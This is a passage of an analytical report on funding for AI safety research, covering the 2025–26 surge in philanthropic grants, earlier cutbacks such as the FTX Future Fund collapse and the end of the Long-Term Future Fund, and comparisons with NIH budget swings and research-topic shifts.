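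Governments reacted faster. Britain announced its £100 million taskforce five months after ChatGPT's release. The release plausibly prompted the taskforce, because ministers had shown little interest in the subject before.

Better AI systems helped increase philanthropic funding in 2025. Coefficient Giving concluded early that year that more capable models had made safety experiments easier, and that researchers now had useful things to study and mainly lacked money and people. It published a detailed call for proposals, simplified its approvals and made more than 200 technical grants during the year.

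Earlier grants had also created organisations able to use more money. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a research training programme whose first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

The 2026 increase was not planned long in advance. In his letter of March 12, Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might start new organisations instead of enlarging existing ones. But he had also been struck that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had, and he mentioned the acceleration he saw with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In a footnote he admitted that extrapolating from recent trends in this way can also drive bubbles.

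By September the forecast was over $1 billion. Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons. One was that timelines had shortened, because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, and the AI companies' revenue growth. The other was that it expected new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving wanted them to grow before the new donors' money arrived. It had also sped up its decisions in the spring. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

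The Hugging Face incident happened on July 11–13 and became public on July 16. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August. It could have reacted to the incident in that time, since it approved the grant to Tsimerman twelve days after first speaking to him. But when it explained the increase, it mentioned the incident only to describe the work of Redwood's chief scientist, who had helped investigate it. The $160 million grant to Resolution also became public in July, but it probably took too long to arrange to be a response to the incident.

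Coefficient Giving was expanding all its programmes. Its biosecurity grants rose from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by September 2026, a growth rate close to that of AI safety. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion and said it expected considerably more funding for such work in future, KSL reports. An AI security incident gives a funder no reason to spend more on malaria or farm animals, so expectations of new wealth and a decision to spend faster explain the growth better than the incident does.

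The July incident may have prompted some smaller commitments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5–20 million to AI companies that inspect one another for risks such as agents escaping from test environments. On September 15 Mercor, a company that supplies training data, announced $5 million for safety research and listed "sandbox escape" among the topics. Both commitments closely match what happened in July, but together they total at most $25 million.

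Most of the growth has come from donors who already cared about the subject. Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all existed before ChatGPT, and they account for nearly two thirds of the increase between the 2025 and 2026 totals. So far, few rich people seem to have started giving large sums in response to a dramatic event.

### Compared with AI investment

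The four largest technology companies plan to spend about $730 billion on capital projects in 2026, roughly 400 times Manifund's total for safety. Anthropic has promised to pay for $895.4 billion of computing, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The amount due within twelve months is 38 times the safety total.

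Data centres cost far more than researchers, so these ratios make safety look more neglected than it is. They also leave out the companies' own safety teams. Comparing the number of staff working on safety and on capability would be fairer, but companies don't generally release those figures.

The gap has narrowed in the past three years. In 2023 the three best-known safety funders gave about $80 million, and the same four companies spent roughly $150 billion, nearly 1,900 times as much. Part of the narrowing comes from counting more funders now. But Coefficient Giving's commitments alone are about six times their 2024 level, while the four companies' capital spending has roughly tripled.

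## What happened when safety funders cut back?

Several funders of AI safety research have failed or withdrawn since 2022, but none clearly did so because AI investment had fallen. The largest sudden loss came from the collapse of a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI broke up a safety team while its business was growing quickly, and the US government changed its priorities after an election. Most established organisations seem to have found other donors. Individuals living on small grants and groups that lost several funders at once had a harder time.

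### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the Future Fund in February 2022. They planned to give at least $100 million in the first year, and possibly up to $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). By September 1 they had awarded $160 million. They had awarded $32 million for AI safety by August, about a fifth of that total. Ought, a non-profit laboratory, was to get $5 million for an AI research assistant, and a Cornell mathematician $1.5 million for alignment theory. At that pace the fund would soon have overtaken Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose public AI safety grants came to $46 million in all of 2023.

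In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, they said they were devastated that the fund would apparently be unable to honour many of its commitments (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

Nobody seems to have published a total for the AI safety grants that FTX left unpaid. The $32 million is the total awarded, and some recipients may never have received all their money. Fortune reported, for example, that a related foundation, Building a Stronger Future, put on hold two payments that the news organisation ProPublica was expecting in April 2023 and April 2024.

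### The claims against grantees

Grantees that had received their money could still lose it. US bankruptcy law allows the managers of a failed company to reclaim gifts the company made while insolvent in its last two years, even if the recipient acted honestly or has already spent the money.

Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, also repaid all its FTX money, as it announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds*. In October 2023 the estate asked a court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. FTX had given the center at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation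 Information* (2023).

The best-documented case is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. It had received about $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it on the agreed work when FTX failed. Lightcone offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused and sued. Lightcone returned about half of the money and spent another 15% of the original amount on lawyers, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a 2024 fundraising appeal by Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization.

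Jaan Tallinn and the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds provided $1.7 million for the settlement, but much of this was an advance. Tallinn would pay Lightcone only half of any grants the fund later recommended for it, until the amount withheld totaled $1.29 million. Lightcone's future grants would therefore partly pay for its 2022 work.

The FTX estate's efforts to recover money from charities cost them a great deal but made almost no difference to FTX's customers. By May 2024 the estate expected to have as much as $16.3 billion to meet about $11 billion in claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). The repayment from Effective Ventures was less than 0.2% of the $16.3 billion. The estate's managers had a duty to collect what they could, and they could not have been sure of a surplus when they began pursuing grantees.

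The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Its passing did not protect grantees that the estate had already sued or that had agreed to extend the deadline, and grantees outside the US might face longer limits under their own countries' laws. One person with a small grant waited until the deadline passed, then gave the whole amount to charity.

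### Higher thresholds in 2023

Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money (Stern, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). But its own donors had become poorer, because shares in Meta, the original source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area that November and set a higher standard when it resumed in January 2023.

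The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made small grants, often to individuals. Its managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average reached a threshold. That threshold had varied between 2.0 and 2.5, but they raised it to 2.9 in 2023. An application averaging 2.7 would have succeeded before the collapse but not after this change.

Bergal (2023), reporting for the fund, attributes the first increase, at the end of 2022, to the fall in overall funding. But the fund was also getting more applications. It averaged 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, so it would probably have had to become more selective even if FTX had survived.

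The higher threshold was not enough to balance the budget, so the managers also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that passed it. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one person who had applied in late April said they had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and a fund manager apologised. When an applicant has to decide whether to take another job, a long silence can do as much harm as a rejection.

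Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) money in 2022. In 2023 it replaced this guaranteed support with a temporary offer of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million, so the LTFF had to raise $1.75 million elsewhere to get the full amount. It did so by December 21, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), but a sister fund that supported effective altruism groups had secured only $1.3 million of its own $3.5 million. The shortage made LTFF grants harder to get, but the fund's yearly giving held steady through 2024.

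### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In mid-2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes". These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It still expected its total giving to keep growing.

The areas included research on wild animals, farmed invertebrates, and whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, as well as support for the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and overlaps with AI safety. Moskovitz said that funding a cause took attention as well as money, since he had to defend the choice and deal with the consequences. When he had little conviction about a cause, he preferred to leave it to donors who felt strongly about it.

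Some recipients lost much more than 5%. Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, even though Habryka believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth supporting. FTX was already gone, so Lightcone had lost two of its three main funders. The third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was paying half its usual share because of the settlement. About half of the fund's advisers also couldn't recommend grants to Lightcone, often because they were friends with its staff.

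Habryka very roughly estimated that Lightcone had one sixth of its 2022 funding left. Its yearly budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. When he published the appeal, it had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending. It survived partly through individual donors, including Vitalik Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, who each gave $1 million in 2023. It also rented out its conference campus in Berkeley, which it expected to bring in about $2.8 million over the following year.

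Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost support for its work on invertebrates, wild animals and digital sentience. McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect research through 2026, according to *Has your organisation lost funding*. Rethink Priorities also raised some money for digital sentience, but without long-term commitments.

Good Ventures reversed part of the decision in October 2025, when it became willing to fund work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

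### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power while OpenAI's total was growing. If the total grows g-fold each year, then after t years the promised amount makes up this share of it:

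0.20 / gᵗ

If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the share would fall to 6.7% after one year and 0.7% after three. OpenAI also didn't publish a schedule, so it could have given the team very little for three years and most of the promised amount in the fourth.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Later that month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people who said the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20% and managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into other research groups, although it still had three years left to deliver the computing power.

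Lack of money is a poor explanation. Investors had valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion a few months earlier, and in December 2023 it had announced $10 million in Superalignment grants for outside researchers. But chips were scarce, and any that the safety team used were unavailable for products or new models. The boom gave OpenAI more computing power but also more profitable uses for it. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to lead similar research, so the field didn't lose his work.

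### Reversals in the US government

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute tested AI models and developed guidance on their risks. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, less than a tenth of what Britain had announced for its taskforce.

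In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left the next month. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks and American competitiveness. It kept testing models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, also evaluated Chinese models, and is still operating in late 2026. Less of its work ended than the new name suggests, though researchers whose projects fit only the earlier, broader remit lost a sponsor.

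The NSF terminated more than a thousand grants in the spring of 2025, mostly on subjects such as diversity and misinformation. The White House then proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, but Congress refused and gave it $8.75 billion for 2026, slightly less than before. The direct damage to technical AI safety research was probably small. The NSF's programme on safe machine learning was always due to make awards only in 2023 and 2024, so its end was not a political decision. AI Forge now pays for research on some of the same problems.

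### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF survived the shortage of 2023, then shrank as other funders were expanding. Manifund found 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025 in its public database, down from 100–200 grants a year previously. The database is incomplete, and seven old grants added over two weeks this autumn more than doubled the recorded total for 2026, to $0.69 million. But late entries are unlikely to explain a drop from $5–6 million to $1.2 million.

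When the managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing the fund, it still had about $3.7 million unspent, three times the grants it had recorded for 2025. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers worked part-time and considered their other work more valuable, and other organisations now made many of the same kinds of grants. Some of the grants he was keenest on, such as those to individuals, companies or policy projects, also created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund.

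The Long-Term Future Fund had come under strain years earlier. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and a former manager admits in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it hadn't stayed fast or reliable as it grew. Parikh doubts that a shortage of hours for reading applications is the main obstacle to distributing billions of dollars well. He thinks good judgement about neglected ideas is scarcer, but accepts that a fund making many small grants benefits from full-time staff.

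About $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining money is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. The launch announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, says the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in its lifetime, an average of about $42,000. The new fund also expects to make mostly small grants, but none had appeared in the public database by November 1.

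Small applicants now have other options. By November BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all in 2026. The grants average about $7,200, so many would pay for a short project but not for a year's work. BlueDot depends partly on Coefficient Giving, which gave it $25.6 million over three years.

Small donors have lost more than small applicants have. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund in the same year. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity can't apply its favourable assessment of the LTFF to a new fund with a different team.

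### Announced money that ran out or never arrived

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have not visibly renewed their joint AI Safety Fund. The original $10 million or so came from the four companies, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The non-profit that ran the fund, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The remaining money is only for narrow projects on urgent problems. Manifund found no new grantees of the fund in 2026, although at least two of the four companies had far more revenue by then than when the fund began.

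The Navigation Fund once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, the money doesn't seem to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website. A research group that had planned around it would have had no grant agreement to enforce.

The OpenAI Foundation hasn't listed the grants it was finalising in June, but they may well exist, so the missing list doesn't yet show that it broke a promise.

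On October 3, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for one alignment researcher because of his public statements. It had announced the recommendation three days earlier with its main grants for 2026. He had already received a faster grant but will not get the rest of the money.

### What caused the cuts

| Case | Main cause | AI investment at the time | Hit hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
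| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Lost wealth | Falling, but for other reasons | Grantees with unpaid awards or claims against them |
| Higher thresholds, 2023 | Lost wealth, more applicants | Falling overall, rising in generative AI | Individuals and new projects |
| Good Ventures, 2024 | Changed strategy | Rising | Lightcone, digital minds research |
| Superalignment, 2024 | Changed strategy | Rising | The team's researchers |
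| US AI Safety Institute, 2025 | Politics | Rising | Work outside national security |
| LTFF, 2025–26 | Shortage of grantmaking staff | Rising | Individuals and small donors |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025–26 | Not explained | Rising | Outside researchers |

FTX collapsed in 2022 because it had misused its customers' money. Its collapse is the only case that could be mistaken for the result of an AI downturn, because private investment in AI fell that year and rising interest rates hurt both technology companies and cryptocurrency. FTX's AI investment was one of its better ones. It bought shares in Anthropic for $500 million, and its estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

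Open Philanthropy's higher standard in 2023 comes closer to showing what happens when technology shares fall, since much of its donors' wealth was in Meta. But Meta's investors were mainly worried about its advertising business and virtual reality spending. All the cuts in the table came before AI shares fell in November 2026, so there is no example yet of AI safety funders losing their money because AI investment collapsed.

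Lightcone probably suffered the most of any organisation whose finances are public, because it faced a recovery claim and then lost a second funder for an unrelated reason. A group with a willing funder could have a much easier time. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, five months after FTX failed. But Lightcone is well known, and could describe its losses to thousands of readers and ask them for help. An individual whose application went unanswered in 2023 may have taken another job, and no grant database records how many did.

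## How do surges and cuts change what safety researchers work on?

AI safety funders have moved much of their money from mathematical theory towards experiments on language models and tests of what those models can do. They had good reasons to do this because the models had improved. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the change in research topics was due to the money. The best evidence on unstable funding comes from American biomedical research, where surges and cuts disrupted laboratories and junior researchers' careers. One study found that cuts reduced basic research in particular.

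### The doubling of the NIH budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of research. The government then kept the budget roughly flat, and by 2007 rising costs had reduced its real value by 10.9% from its 2004 peak, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology.

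*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) compared applications for the NIH's standard research grant before and after the agency's budget doubled.

| New projects | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |

Scientists applied for grants more often while funding was growing. They applied even more often once it became scarce, because a laboratory about to run out of money can submit several proposals. Only 7.9% of first submissions succeeded in 2006, down from 17% in 2003.

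New awards fell by 20% although the budget had stopped growing rather than collapsed. Multi-year grants help explain this. Suppose an agency gives only four-year grants and pays for them in equal yearly instalments. If B is its budget and N is the yearly cost of the grants it starts in a given year, then in year t it can start:

Nₜ = Bₜ − (Nₜ₋₁ + Nₜ₋₂ + Nₜ₋₃)

An agency with a steady budget of $100 million might start $25 million of grants each year. If its budget rises to $110 million, it can start $35 million of grants that year. If the budget then stays at $110 million, it can start only $25 million the following year, a fall of 29% even though its budget wasn't cut.

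Freeman and Van Reenen argue that growing quickly is also wasteful. They assume that disruption rises faster than the size of the expansion. If it rose with the square of the size, opening ten laboratories in one year would cause five times as much disruption as opening two a year for five years. They did not measure this disruption at the NIH, though they cite other studies that found high adjustment costs in research.

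Much of the harm fell on junior researchers. Laboratories hired more postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) during the doubling, and afterwards those postdocs competed for permanent jobs whose number had stopped growing. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum argued that research funding creates later demand for more funding, because laboratories spend it on training people who will need grants of their own.

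It is less clear that newcomers lost out on grants. Teitelbaum reported that early-career scientists' share of NIH awards fell from 23% in 1998 to 15% in 2005. But in Freeman and Van Reenen's table, first-time recipients' share stayed close to 23% from 1998 to 2006, presumably because the two counts define a newcomer differently. The average age of first-time recipients was also rising long before the NIH budget doubled.

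There was no equivalent agency with a steady budget to compare the NIH with. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that fierce competition pushed scientists towards low-risk, fashionable topics, but they give no data on what the scientists studied.

### Late grants and cuts to whole fields

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) makes a better comparison, using payment records from 31 American universities to track monthly spending by laboratories whose main NIH grant was expiring. All of them eventually got the grant renewed, but some waited more than 30 days, and the paper compares their spending with that of laboratories whose renewals arrived on time.

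Laboratories with only one such grant spent 52% less than the comparison group over 16 months, and 96% less in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in payments to staff. Their spending caught up about nine months after the old grant expired. Laboratories with several grants kept their spending stable.

The delays were not random, and the NIH may have renewed its preferred projects first. Tham also couldn't see universities' own funding, so some people who disappeared from the grant records may have kept their jobs. His estimates of the effect on publications were too imprecise to show whether the delays reduced their number.

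*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He et al., 2023) provides the best evidence that cuts change the kind of research people do. It compares researchers whose narrow field temporarily lost at least 40% of its federal funding with researchers whose fields had no such cut. The data cover about 18,000 people at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017.

Affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. Their chance of founding a high-technology company fell by about 80% relative to the average, while their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. The extra patents were of lower quality and more often belonged to companies. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, partly offsetting the loss. Babina and colleagues think companies' control over the results best explains the pattern, because a shortage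 of money alone should have reduced patents too.

The publication data come from PubMed, a biomedical database that leaves out most computer science. It is still reasonable to infer from other fields that AI safety researchers who lose independent grants would also move to company money and more commercially useful work.

The comparison with biomedical careers is also imperfect. FAR.AI, a non-profit safety laboratory, plans to double its research staff from 15 to more than 30 within a year and train over 20 fellows annually, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If funding stopped growing, its trainees might have the same trouble as the NIH's postdocs, but many could find work at AI companies if those companies were still hiring.

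### From theory to experiments

In the 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on the mathematics of idealised agents. Its researchers asked, for example, how a program should make decisions if other programs can predict what it will do, and how to design a system that would let people switch it off. They needed little equipment, and few AI systems at the time would have been useful for testing their answers. Researchers were later able to run experiments on language models.

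*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), the best-known count of the effect on grants, used the public database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and found $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) accounted for 68% of it. Funding for everything else had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the analysis projected $10.8 million for all of 2024, a drop of 83% in two years.

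The real fall was probably smaller. The author spent only a few hours on the count, classified most grants by their titles, and worked from a list missing many of that year's grants. Coefficient Giving later put its 2024 spending on technical safety research at $46 million. If that figure covers the same kinds of work, and none of the missing grants were for evaluations, then evaluations made up 41% of the total and other work had still fallen by 56% since 2022.

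There is no similar count for 2026, but the largest grants Coefficient Giving has announced this year suggest that the mix has changed again.

| Recipient | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment theory and experiments |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Controlling AI systems that people can't trust |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Benchmarks, data on AI progress, economics |
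| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety |

More than half of this money went to two organisations with a strong interest in theory. But the four grants add up to less than a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and Resolution hasn't said how it will divide its budget between theory and experiments. The table is therefore good evidence that theory can attract large grants again, but it is weak evidence about theory's share of the total.

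Company-backed money has favoured evaluation. The AI Safety Fund recipients announced by the Frontier Model Forum include a group testing whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, another measuring cyber risks from agents that operate computers, and a third building a benchmark and studying how much AI helps people. Companies can use such tests because they need to know what a model can do before they release it.

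Grants only partly explain which topics researchers choose. Between 2023 and 2025, safety papers rose from 1.5% to 6.1% of those accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three major machine-learning conferences. Interpretability, rather than evaluation, has been the most common safety topic since 2019. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of one author's dataset, found that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The $1 million figure is probably far too low, because companies fund much of this research themselves and general grants to laboratories don't name a topic. Even so, many people clearly work on interpretability without a grant for it.

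### How funders influence the choice of topic

Funding changes what researchers work on most directly through calls for proposals. Most of the evaluation grants in the 2024 count came from one call for language model benchmarks. Such a call can attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. For example, Open Philanthropy gave a chemistry group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena about $829,000 to test whether AI agents could work out the structure of organic molecules. Critics objected that some academics with benchmark grants were also building better agents, so the money may have advanced capability as well.

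Later calls were broader. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* went still further, inviting ideas from learning theory, information theory and the cognitive sciences, with grants of up to £1 million or sometimes more. UK AISI, which runs the programme, has announced its first 60 grants. OpenAI's contribution is $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the programme's £27 million, according to *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company says it wants to support conceptual work that people can do outside the largest AI companies.

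Funders' timelines matter too. Suppose there is a fixed chance h each year that very advanced AI arrives, and that research finished after that comes too late. The chance that a project lasting d years finishes in time is:

(1 − h)ᵈ

If h, the chance each year that it becomes too late for the results to be useful, is 10%, a two-year project has an 81% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has a 35% chance. A funder should prefer the longer project only if its results would be at least 2.3 times as valuable for the same money. If h is 30%, the chances fall to 49% and 3%, and the longer project's results must be about 17 times as valuable. A funder whose timelines shorten therefore has good reason to drop slow work, even if its opinion of that work hasn't changed.

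The formula understates the value of theory in one respect, because a ten-year project can produce useful results in its third year. AI could also make theory faster. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* describes Resolution's plan for "semiautomated alignment theory", in which AI systems would presumably do part of the work. If the plan succeeded, short timelines would be a weaker reason to avoid theory.

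In 2025, Coefficient Giving set up a team to plan for very powerful AI within a few years. Its other AI teams work by subject and hedge across different timelines. Coefficient Giving also thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if such AI takes longer to arrive.

Theory can look more neglected in a count of grant dollars than in a count of researchers, because some researchers cost more to fund than others. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for the best people. Suppose a field has ten theorists and ten experimenters, all earning $150,000, and each experimenter also uses $150,000 of computing. Experiments would then receive two thirds of the money with half of the people.

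### Large grants and too few grantmakers

Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is the clearest example of the new scale. Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's organisation, began in June 2026 as Sequent and within weeks had a commitment roughly four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a non-profit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution wants either to find ways to be more confident that AI systems are aligned or to show why alignment is hard. An explanation of why alignment is hard would be difficult to sell as a product, so a philanthropist is a natural funder for it.

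Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first, though Resolution hopes to add others. Resolution also plans to give a small part of the money to outside researchers, so its staff will have some influence over which other alignment projects get support.

Grants have generally become larger. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $1.7 million on average. The 75 listed for 2026 by November 1 averaged $3.2 million, or about $6 million including the Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman grants missing from the list. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks date from this year.

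A funder in a hurry will tend to give large sums to organisations it already knows, partly because it is short of staff. Coefficient Giving has 43 people working on AI grants, so each would have to direct about $23 million to reach $1 billion. If they made grants as small as the Long-Term Future Fund's average of $42,000, they would need almost 24,000 of them, or more than 550 per person. Investigating a small grant takes less time than investigating a large one, but nowhere near 500 times less.

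Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. When it recruited AI grantmakers this spring, it expected each to direct more than $30 million in the first year and warned that an unfilled grantmaker position usually meant money went unspent for another year. It extended the application deadline to May 24 because too few people had applied. By October 15 its careers page listed no open positions, though it still accepted general expressions of interest.

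Critics of this explanation said that several well-known safety organisations could each have used another $10 million, and that funding them would have taken little investigation. They also asked why the Survival and Flourishing Fund could manage with part-time advisers. Its twelve advisers recommended 115 grants this year. Coefficient Giving's AI staff replied that some of those organisations wanted other funders, some were waiting for a review, and more money for others would not meet its funding standard. They also wanted new staff to spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and people to start organisations to fill them.

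Part-time advisers have also caused problems. The head of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds admitted that this year's process had caused confusion and delays, and that some recommended applications received nothing. Outside philanthropy, one NIH institute warned that it might leave up to $500 million unused because it lacked the staff to process grants, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies*.

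Grantmakers have more influence over topics when they recruit founders than when they choose among applications. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals to make time to recruit them. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million and includes a list of projects it wants. Someone with an idea that isn't on the list can still apply, but has to convince a small number of busy people.

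### Does the money crowd out slow research?

One reading is that funders follow the evidence. Experiments on real models can show within months whether a method works, and governments and companies need evaluations now. The other is that the surge has drawn people and attention away from theoretical and independent work that might matter more in the long run. The 2024 count raised the concern that evaluations would reveal when dangerous systems had arrived without preventing anyone from building them.

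MIRI's history supports the first reading. In January 2024 MIRI, the best-known organisation for agent theory, announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. It had received nearly $20 million in cryptocurrency less than three years earlier, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for the change.

Funders have also continued to pay for theory. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how difficult problems are for computers to solve. With the Alignment Project, Resolution and Tsimerman's institute, theory may well have more money in 2026 than ever, even if its share of the total is smaller than it was ten years ago.

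The case for crowding out is better for independent researchers who want to pursue their own ideas. Several small programmes support them, but most turn away far more people than they fund:

- The Corrigibility Research Fund studies how to make AI systems accept correction from people. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.
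- The website grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the projects, so there was no money for most of the ones they liked.
- ILIAD funds foundational alignment research, including by people outside universities. It doesn't publish the size of its grants, and an earlier call for theoretical work on simple neural networks is no longer on its website.

High rejection rates don't prove that large grants caused the shortage, because more people now want to work on AI safety and some applications are weak. Reviewers at grantmaking.ai screened out 143 of the 581 applications before the final choice. Large grants also crowd out independent work only if the money or the researchers would otherwise have gone to it, and a donor who gives $160 million to Resolution might never have considered thousands of individual grants.

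The number of small grants has grown quickly, mostly because of BlueDot Impact. Its 1,181 rapid grants averaged about $3,000, and its 95 career transition grants averaged about $59,000. A career transition grant could support someone for much of a year, but it is meant for people moving into full-time safety or biosecurity work. Small grants that would let an established independent theorist spend five years on one problem are much harder to find.

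Lightcone Commons might fill part of this gap, since its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who know agent theory well. Outsiders can't see how much money went to independent or theoretical researchers until it publishes its first grants.

*Regranting in 2026* argues that small grants can have large effects. In July 2023, two donors on Manifund gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, an interpretability project with no previous funding. Bloom and Neuronpedia later worked together on tools that interpretability researchers now use widely. The piece is an appeal for more such grants, so its examples are successes chosen from a larger group. Both grants also funded experimental work, which produced something other people could try within months. A theorist may have nothing comparable to show when a six-month grant runs out.

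The Long-Term Future Fund's old applications could provide a better test, because some of the proposals it turned down after raising its threshold in 2023 would have received money a year earlier. A researcher with access to the scores could track similar applicants from before and after the change to see who stayed in the field, joined a company or changed topic. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

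## What would an AI market crash do to safety research?

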